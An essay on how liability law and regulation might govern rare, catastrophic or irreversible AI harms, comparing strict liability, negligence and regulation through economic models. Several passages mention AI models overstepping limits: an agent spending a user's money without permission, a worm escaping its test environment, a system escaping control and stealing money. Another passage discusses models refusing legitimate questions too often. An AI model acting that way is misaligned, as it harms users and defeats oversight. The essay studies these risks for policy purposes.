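# Can outcome-based rules govern AI harms that are rare, delayed or irreversible?

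## What is an outcome-based rule, and what are the alternatives?

An outcome-based rule is a legal rule that attaches consequences to results and leaves the means to whoever must obey it. A court that makes a factory pay for poisoning a river applies one, and so does an inspector who checks that the factory's discharge stays under a fixed limit. Neither tells the factory which filter to buy. The alternative is to prescribe the means in advance, such as by requiring a particular filter, a written safety plan, or a permit before the factory opens. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea of regulating by results back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required the builder of a house to "make the walls solid" but didn't specify how.

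Governments need rules of either kind because of externalities, the costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not paid for it. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes has reason to spend too little on preventing it. Artificial intelligence has made the choice between the two kinds of rule a current policy question. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and nobody can list in advance everything people will do with those models, which is an argument for letting developers decide how to prevent harm. But the worst harms from these models may be rare, ruinously large, hard to trace, slow to appear or impossible to undo, and an outcome-based rule requires that somebody can observe the harm, identify who caused it and charge them for it.

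### When the law intervenes, and what it examines

When a rule takes effect is a separate question from what a court or regulator examines in applying it, though people often confuse the two. The terms *ex ante* (before harm occurs) and *ex post* (after it) describe only timing. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) distinguishes three points at which the state can intervene. It can prevent an act, as when it fences off a reservoir or refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can penalise an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for lacking sprinklers although no fire has broken out. Or it can wait for harm and then impose a sanction, as tort law (the law of civil wrongs) does.

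In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they target. A process requirement, which they call management-based regulation, governs planning by requiring the company to assess its risks and write procedures for them. A design standard governs acting by specifying a technology or a step. A performance standard governs output.

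*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on high-hazard industries from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, also distinguishes rules by scale. "Micro" rules address one contributor to a problem, such as sulphur dioxide emissions. "Macro" rules, such as a general duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards, address the problem itself. The National Academies place tort liability among the macro rules about ends, and call only that group "outcome-based regulation". In its wider sense, the term also covers performance standards, because they too let the company choose the means.

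Six kinds of rule come up again and again in the debate over AI:

| Rule | When the law intervenes | What it examines | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After harm | The harm and its cause | A demolition firm pays for a neighbour's broken windows, however carefully it worked | A developer pays for damage from a computer worm that its model wrote, however carefully it tested the model |
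| Negligence | After harm | The harm, its cause and the defendant's care | A driver who was reading a text message pays for hitting a pedestrian | A developer pays because it released a model without checking how criminals could misuse it |
| Performance standard | Usually before harm | Measured or predicted results | The occupants of a building must be able to leave it within a set time | An AI-assisted braking system must pass the same test as any other brakes |
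| Design standard | Usually before harm | Technical features and safeguards | A hotel must have sprinklers | A chatbot must offer a crisis line to a user who asks for instructions for self-harm |
| Process requirement | Usually before harm | Plans, tests, records and audits | A meat processor must analyse the hazards at each stage of production | A developer must run a documented risk-management system |
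| Licensing | Before the act | Whatever the licence demands | A restaurant may not open until it passes an inspection | A developer may not release a powerful model until a regulator agrees |

Negligence is hard to classify because harm triggers the case but the company's conduct decides it. A company that caused terrible damage pays nothing if the court finds that it took reasonable care. A judge or jury that names the precaution a careful company would have taken comes close to setting a design standard after the fact. Performance standards are hard to classify for the opposite reason. They concern results, but an inspector can test a car's brakes before any crash. Licensing determines only when a company must satisfy the regulator. A regulator may grant a licence based on test results, a required safeguard or a convincing safety plan, so the National Academies treat permits and licences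 as a way of enforcing rules, not as a separate type.

### How a tort claim works

A tort claim begins when someone who has suffered harm sues the person or company they hold responsible. Most claims are for negligence, which CALI's *Negligence Elements and Defenses*, a lesson for American law students, divides into duty, breach, causation and damages. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking less than reasonable care. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach (cause in fact) and that the two were connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause). Proximate cause often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Finally, the claimant must have suffered a loss that the law recognises.

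*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts a small Canadian dispute that fits the pattern. In November 2022, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, but the airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to ask before they flew. An airline owes its customers reasonable care over the information on its website, the chatbot's answer was wrong, and Moffatt lost the discount because he relied on it. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled in his favour and held the airline responsible for everything on its site, including the chatbot.

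The outcome of claims against frontier developers would be harder to predict. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law. But they found little if any case law on general-purpose models, and they expect courts to differ over misuse. If a criminal uses the model to write the worm, one court may ask whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, while another may treat the crime as an intervening cause that relieves the developer of liability.

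Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the claimant need not prove breach. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the standard examples, rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger, and argues for extending strict liability to frontier AI. American courts reserve this form of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges hesitate to add to the list. Product liability, a set of special rules for manufacturers, combines strict and negligence-like standards in a mix that varies by state.

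Courts also need different information to apply the two standards. In the basic economic model set out in *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a court applying negligence must determine how much care the defendant should have taken and how much they took. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, though it must still establish who caused it. This makes strict liability considerably easier to apply to a technology that few judges understand.

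A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. If the defendant behaved badly enough, the court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) limits their size. Utah's courts had awarded a couple $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against their own insurer, which had refused to settle claims against them after a fatal crash. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award as excessive. It set no rigid ceiling, but it expected few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages to survive constitutional review. The ratio matters for AI because some proposals would use punitive damages to charge a company for more harm than its victims can prove.

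### How rules work before anyone is hurt

A performance standard can be loose or tight. Coglianese and Nash give the example of a railway that must control trackside vegetation. A loose rule may require that the vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight one may require it to stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule leaves more to the judgement of both railway and inspector. Standards also differ in whether performance is measured or predicted. A monitor in a smokestack measures actual emissions, whereas a computer simulation of a nuclear plant only predicts how the plant would perform. A regulator who dictates how to build the simulation brings back much of the prescription that the standard was meant to avoid.

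*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns that performance-based standards work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. All three are difficult for general-purpose AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) considers it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the ordinary test for brakes, because brakes have a clear purpose. There is no single test like that for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and talks to lonely teenagers.

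Design standards are attractive because an inspector can quickly see whether a company has complied. But they require the regulator to know the right answer in advance, and Coglianese and Crum show how easily a sensible-looking rule can fail. A ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating if the model picked up the same pattern from postal codes. Coglianese and Crum accept narrow design rules where the danger is specific and well understood, as with the chatbot and the crisis line. The European Union's AI Act contains similarly prescriptive rules. Article 10 sets standards for the statistical properties of the data behind certain systems, and Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including social scoring.

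Process requirements became popular where regulators could neither specify the right technique nor easily see a bad result. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which regularly missed microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture adopted a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points, which Coglianese and Lazer describe. Each processor charts its production, identifies the hazards at every stage, and picks the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. Processors don't need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors may examine the plans and records and take their own samples.

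Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach suits industries whose members differ widely and whose social outputs are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions, and they point to Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. But the National Academies observe that an agency may lack the expertise to judge whether a company's plan is sound, or whether the company is carrying it out.

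### Which harms cause trouble

In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel notes that OpenAI had built in safeguards against this kind of action. An outcome-based rule could easily deal with this incident because the reporter noticed the loss and knew whose product had caused it, the company could afford to pay, and a refund would have made up for the loss. Five features of harm can remove these advantages.

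Some harms are so rare that an industry can run for years without one. A nuclear meltdown is the usual example. An AI counterpart is an advanced system that escapes control and pursues its own goals, a danger that, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), arises in development as well as in later use. The prospect of a penalty may not change a company's behaviour when the harm is rare because, as the National Academies point out, managers may believe that the accident will not happen. Rarity also leaves regulators with almost no incidents from which to measure performance. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, even expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing novel risks.

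A harm may be so large that the company responsible cannot pay for it. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. *Catastrophic Liability* raises the possibility that someone could steal an advanced AI system and use it to speed up the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Lawyers and economists call a company that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that liability gives such a company no financial reason to guard against the part of the harm that exceeds its resources.

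Outcome-based rules are difficult to apply when it is hard to establish who caused a harm. Shavell explains that when people living near a polluting factory develop cancer, the factory should pay only for the cases it caused. Other carcinogens will have caused some of the other cases. With AI, if a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose model it was.

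Delay, or latency, is the time between the act that causes a harm and the harm's appearance. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it favoured men, a bias it had learned from past applications. A similar tool in wide use could turn away qualified women for years before anyone compared its results for men and women. Delay can make a claim harder to bring because, by the time the harm appears, the records may have disappeared and the company may have closed.

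When a harm is irreversible, a court may be unable to remedy it. No payment brings back an extinct species, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous. Courts award money for deaths, so permanence alone does not make an outcome-based rule unworkable. The problem is more serious when the harm keeps spreading after the court has ruled, or when it destroys something that money could not replace.

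## When does the threat of damages make a company careful enough?

Economists who study accident law start with a company deciding how much to spend on safety. If the company spends c on care, it has a chance p(c) of causing a harm of size h. More care lowers that chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, or c + p(c)h. The best level of care minimizes this sum, which happens when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

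If a company spends c on care and must pay h whenever it causes harm, its expected cost is c + p(c)h, where p(c) is the probability of harm at that level of care. This is also the expected cost to society, so self-interest leads the company to the best level of care. Shavell credits a 1973 paper by Brown with the first proof of this.

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and $200 million of extra testing and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.5%.

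| | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $0 | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | $1 billion |
| With the precaution | $200 million | 0.5% of $100 billion = $500 million | $700 million |

The precaution costs $200 million and prevents $500 million in expected harm, so a company that expects to pay full damages will take it. If the precaution cost $600 million, the company would refuse, and on these figures that would be the right decision. In this model, liability is supposed to make companies take the precautions that are worth their cost, which results in less than the maximum possible safety.

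### Does liability reduce accidents in practice?

There is less evidence than theory on whether the threat of damages makes people more careful. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote that after four decades of research the answer was "maddeningly inconclusive". Car accidents offered a test, because from the 1970s several places adopted no-fault schemes, which reduced what a careless driver had to pay. Some researchers found that deaths rose markedly in New Zealand and Quebec, while others, using data from American states, found no effect.

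Hospitals provide a better test. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that such caps were associated with higher rates of preventable injury to patients. An earlier working paper version, which Engstrom reviewed, compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in the period and estimated the increase at 10% to 15%. Most of the injuries were not fatal and care worsened gradually, which could explain why studies that counted deaths soon after a reform had missed the effect. Zabinski and Black measured injuries from hospital billing records, which omit many of them, and acknowledged that some other change in the five states might have caused the increase.

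An effect of that size is surprising because malpractice law gives doctors so little financial reason to take more care. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurers pay most of the awards, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on their own record. Other studies have found less effect. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after damage caps, although it did find signs of improvement where states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and reported that most showed no link between liability risk and the quality of care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had pooled subtle legal reforms with different measures of risk, such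 as premiums, which may have hidden real effects. It added that doctors tend to understand the law poorly and respond little to actual differences in their exposure. A developer with a large legal department should notice a change in liability sooner than a surgeon would, and it would pay more of the damages itself if its insurers cap their cover.

The right to sue for damages can also make potential victims less careful. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had designed and built each plane long before it reached that age, so *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) could hold their care fixed and examine how owners and pilots responded to losing the right to sue. The study used a sample of 20,000 aircraft covering 1982 to 2003. Once a plane passed the cutoff, its pilots flew it less,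 especially at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to the final estimate quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

So people take more care when they bear the loss themselves, as the theory predicts. But the study does not show whether the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers build safer planes. It also gives a reason not to put every loss on the manufacturer, because users can prevent accidents too. A business that lets an AI agent run its payroll system, for example, can check the results. Shavell's remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to victims who failed to take reasonable care to protect themselves. This defence works less well when the careless user is not the victim.

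### What rarity changes

All of this evidence concerns accidents common enough to count. A catastrophe might happen once in a century or never, but rarity alone does not change the calculation. If the harm in the example were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.1% to 0.05%, which would still save $500 million in expected harm. Most companies that buy the precaution will never learn whether they needed it, but a company that weighs its expected costs and could pay the damages should still buy it.

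But the people who run a company may have less reason to be careful than the company itself. If the 1% in the example were a yearly chance, an executive who planned to leave after five years would have a 95% chance of leaving before anything happened. The $200 million would reduce profits, and perhaps the executive's bonus, immediately. Shareholders who hold their stock for a year or two have a similar outlook.

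A company's precautions also depend on how large it thinks the risk is. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%, and that a precaution would halve it. The developer will expect the precaution to save $50 million, and will reject it if it costs more than that, even though it would really save $500 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. The developers most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. Competition could therefore favor the companies least influenced by the threat of damages.

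Experience does little to correct such mistakes when the harm is rare. A hospital that stops washing its instruments will soon see more infections. But if two developers each release 20 models, one with a 1% chance of disaster per release and the other with a 0.5% chance, the first has an 82% chance of causing no disasters and the second a 90% chance. An investor, a judge or the developers themselves could hardly tell from the two records which developer was safer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts develop the law only as fast as cases reach them, that a claim can take years or decades to reach judgment, and that the parties settle most viable claims before a court can rule. For a rare harm, the first clear ruling on what the law requires might come after the first disaster.

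### When regulation does better

If a company can misjudge its own risks, a regulator might judge them better. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable.

A company that knows more than the government about its risks, and about the cost of reducing them, will choose better precautions than a regulator would impose. This usually favors liability, and a frontier developer does know far more than any official about its training methods and test results. But that advantage shrinks when nobody understands the risk, and a regulator that collected incident reports from every developer could know more about some dangers than any single company.

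The second consideration is ability to pay, which favours regulation where a company would be judgment-proof.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. If victims of the $100 billion disaster had only a one-in-three chance of suing successfully, the precaution would save the developer about $167 million in expected damages. That is less than its $200 million cost, so the developer would do better to skip it. Because this precaution costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent, it would be worth buying as long as the chance of a successful suit was above 40%. The threshold would be much higher for a precaution that cost only slightly less than the expected harm it prevented.

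Finally, liability has an advantage in administrative cost when accidents are rare. Lawyers and courts cost money only after someone is harmed, while inspectors must visit safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and inspecting them would cost very little compared with a $100 billion loss.

Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. An airline chatbot's mistake looks like an ordinary accident, while a stolen model that helps someone make a weapon looks like a serious hazard. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together was generally better than using either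 alone.

### Should liability be the centre of AI governance?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play an important but subsidiary role. In their view, courts can judge each case on its facts while regulators struggle to update their rules, and dozens of state courts would be harder for a company to capture than one agency. The threat of damages also gives companies another reason to obey safety regulations, because courts treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence. Still, the researchers would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Besides the problems of proof and payment, they noted that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" liability would be unfair, and that no one can easily sue over damage to an election.

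Three months later, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that their priorities should be reversed. The textbook answer to an externality is to make whoever creates it pay. A tax does this well for climate change, because officials can measure a power station's carbon dioxide emissions but can't trace a particular flood to them. Weil expects AI to be the reverse, because officials could hardly calculate a tax on the danger a training run creates but could often trace an injury to a system and its developer.

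Weil's second argument is that an agency writing safety rules must estimate the dangers of a technology it understands less well than the companies do, so it will make some rules too strict and others too lax. A developer facing full liability would probably adopt any clearly worthwhile safety practice without a rule requiring it. Liability also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

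The third argument is that a company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for safety measures that don't exist yet. Regulators can't prescribe a method for making arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, because nobody knows one. They can require companies to adopt established practices, but they can't easily require them to discover better ones.

This third argument is narrower than it first appears, as Weil (2024) explains in a companion essay, *The limits of liability*. He describes safety research as a public good, meaning that one company's use of an idea leaves no less for others and that the idea is hard to keep secret. Liability rewards a developer for reducing its own damages, but not for the catastrophes that its discovery helps competitors avoid. Weil would therefore add prizes and public subsidies. He also accepts that liability does little to restrain governments,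 foreign developers with no assets where the injury occurs, or a company that publishes research and so leads its rivals to move faster and less carefully.

Because courts are slow, Weil wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance, since companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages. That would remove much of the legal uncertainty but wouldn't correct an executive's overconfidence, for which he proposes compulsory insurance. For catastrophic harm, he also proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a much larger danger, and his case depends on them. Weil agrees that without them, existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly.

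### Strict liability or negligence

Weil's argument about new safety research applies only to strict liability. As he reads negligence law, a developer that follows established practice has taken reasonable care, so it gains nothing by inventing better safety methods.

In the basic economic model, both strict liability and negligence lead the developer to buy the $200 million precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer $500 million in expected damages. Under negligence, a court that knew the figures would find the developer careless for skipping a precaution worth more than it costs, so by spending $200 million the developer avoids all liability, which would otherwise be an expected $1 billion.

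The rules differ in who bears the $500 million of expected harm that remains after the precaution. Strict liability leaves it with the developer, while negligence leaves it with the victims. Suppose the release would earn the developer $600 million before safety costs and damages:

| | Developer under strict liability | Developer under negligence | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
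| Precaution | −$200 million | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Remaining expected harm | −$500 million | $0 | −$500 million |
| Result | −$100 million | +$400 million | −$100 million |

Negligence allows this release even though society would be better off without it, while strict liability stops it. Shavell calls this a problem of activity levels. Courts applying negligence usually ask how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it less or not at all. Negligence also misses precautions that courts can't observe. For example, judges can't know how often a motorist checks the mirror, so they can't make it part of the standard of care. Under strict liability, the motorist has a reason to check because they pay for every crash.

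Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mainly because general-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer. That table omits these benefits. If they came to $300 million, society would gain $200 million from the release, but the developer would still lose $100 million under strict liability and would cancel it. On these figures, strict liability blocks a release that would benefit society whenever the uncaptured benefits exceed $100 million, while negligence allows one that would do more harm than good if they are smaller. Nobody has a good estimate of either the uncaptured benefits or the developer's loss under strict liability for a real model.

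Ramakrishnan's examples are mostly of misuse. In one, a model teaches a beginner to program well enough that the student later breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model helps people send emails faster, and one of those people is a criminal. It would be strange to make the developer pay in either case, and a developer who had to pay would make its models less useful to everyone else. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, and Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of liability concerns, then resumed soon after the 1994 law.

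Weil proposes charging developers for the harm and subsidising the benefits separately, which is also Shavell's position. Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be precise enough. For example, a model may have to decide how freely to answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few intend to hurt themselves. A general grant wouldn't change what the developer stands to lose when the model answers, so under strict liability the developer would still have it refuse too often. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no government is likely to run one. Ramakrishnan's objection seems right for everyday information, where refusing is the developer's easiest precaution and ordinary users lose useful answers. It is weaker for a model that steals money on its own initiative, since preventing that takes nothing useful away from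 anybody.

One possible compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the line would be hard to draw. Attacking a power grid may count, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in complex software should, since defenders need that capability as much as attackers do. A court would end up weighing risks against benefits, as it does under negligence. The objection is weaker if a legislature names a few capabilities in advance, although the list would need regular revision.

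On malfunctions, supporters of negligence and supporters of strict liability disagree less than those labels suggest. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour when it does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The victim's family would not need to identify a test that the developer had skipped. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful, which would not be a defence under strict liability.

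Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more sharply about failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that negligence has "no purchase" on dangerous behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had no way of reducing a serious danger, but released the model anyway, would risk punitive damages. This answers the claim that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to release a model. But the court would then have to weigh the model's overall benefits against its risks, which strict liability avoids and which is much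 harder than identifying a missing safeguard.

The choice of rule also matters to Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating risks. Under negligence, a record of careful testing may help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but it may also show that the company knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that strict liability might help for some risks, because victims would no longer need evidence of fault. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem at best, because proof that a company ignored a known danger would still expose it to punitive damages and probably to larger awards for pain and suffering. He concludes that the government, or independent experts with legal authority, must make sure developers investigate the risks, whichever liability rule the courts apply.

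## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay for?

A developer buys the $200 million precaution because it expects to pay for all of a $100 billion disaster, but a court can't collect more than the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes the victim $100,000. That person loses $30,000, just as they would if they owed only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to take care.

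If a court could reach assets worth A, a company that spends c on care has an expected cost of c + p(c) × min(h, A), where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This equals the expected cost to society only if A is at least as large as h.

Suppose the developer has $20 billion. The precaution still cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% and spares society $500 million in expected harm. But it saves the developer only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The developer would need at least $40 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. If the disaster were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the developer would need $400 billion, although the precaution would be worth just as much to society.

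The limit also affects which risks a company takes on. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spends too little on running it safely.

### Does negligence work better than strict liability?

In Shavell's model, negligence copes better with this problem. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the developer's chance of losing everything. Under negligence, it removes that chance altogether, so it saves the developer twice as much:

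| Payable assets | Saving under strict liability | Buys the precaution? | Saving under negligence | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | No | $100 million | No |
| $20 billion | $100 million | No | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $30 billion | $150 million | No | $300 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $250 million | Yes | $500 million | Yes |

Strict liability also becomes worse at stopping releases that do more harm than good. With the release that would earn $600 million, a developer with $30 billion would skip the precaution under strict liability. It would expect to pay $300 million in damages and make a $300 million profit, while society would lose $400 million. Under negligence, the developer would buy the precaution and society would lose $100 million.

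Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines that a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so the extra profit gives it a financial reason to choose the more dangerous release.

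Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help the developer persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. If the developer had $800 billion and the safer release raised its chance of winning the case from 10% to 30%, it would save an expected $1.6 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's top lawyer could tell its leaders that careful testing offers some protection against ruin, which would not be true under strict liability. But $1.6 billion is small next to the $40 billion in expected harm that the safer release would avoid. If the riskier release earned $2 billion more, the developer would still choose it.

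A second example from Ramakrishnan shows more clearly where negligence stops working. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm, and it can choose among three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
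| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to do better. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive regime, avoiding liability costs $200 million, so the developer chooses the basic one again. A stricter standard of care can therefore lead to less safety when a company has far too little money to pay for the harm.

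### Can today's developers pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) considered whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI companies. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money, because most of their value lay in software, know-how and staff.

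Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. The race for market share, pressure from investors and founders' optimism seemed at least as important. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. They might not, but $20 billion is a measure of what insurers can bear, and a stolen or malfunctioning model could do far more damage than that.

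Trout's figure for Anthropic's value, about $60 billion, is also out of date. After the company's first day of trading in November 2026, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). On paper, that would cover the $100 billion disaster 17 times over. But a company's market value is an estimate of its future profits, not money it has available to pay victims. To raise that money, Anthropic would have to sell new shares or borrow, just after a disaster had frightened its customers and perhaps led governments to shut down its main product. The same disaster could wipe out much of the company's market value. Victims would also have to compete with others owed money by Anthropic for what was left. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that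 the company had committed itself to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

Shareholders would suffer from that fall in value even if victims never received the money. Trout cites the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion, halving a 1% chance of it is worth $8.75 billion to the shareholders, far more than the precaution costs. This is a good reason to expect a very valuable developer to guard against its own destruction. But it gives the developer no reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one, since either would destroy the company.

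The prospect of a government rescue weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions, which Trout calls charity hazard. A developer with $50 billion would buy the precaution because it saves $250 million. If the developer saw a one-in-four chance that the government would spare it the loss, the saving would drop to about $188 million, less than the precaution costs, and the developer wouldn't buy it. Trout thinks a rescue is becoming more likely as American politicians of both parties come to see AI as vital to national security and the economy. Help could also take the form of emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans or government contracts. But Trout found little sign of such charity after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and a disaster that turned the public against AI might bring harsher regulation instead.

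### What did companies do when courts protected them?

A large company can also limit its losses by putting risky work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Limited liability normally protects the parent from its subsidiary's debts, so victims can collect only what the subsidiary has.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies what happened when American courts strengthened parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities. The Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Others had used a narrower test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a narrow test for the whole country, making a parent liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility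 itself.

The ruling therefore changed the law in some parts of the country and left it much the same in others. Akey and Appel compared plants in these two sets of places before and after the ruling, using federal records of toxic releases from the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a downturn in one industry or at one company should not explain the results.

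Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, and they didn't produce more or hire more people. The change was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, where the parent's protection mattered most.

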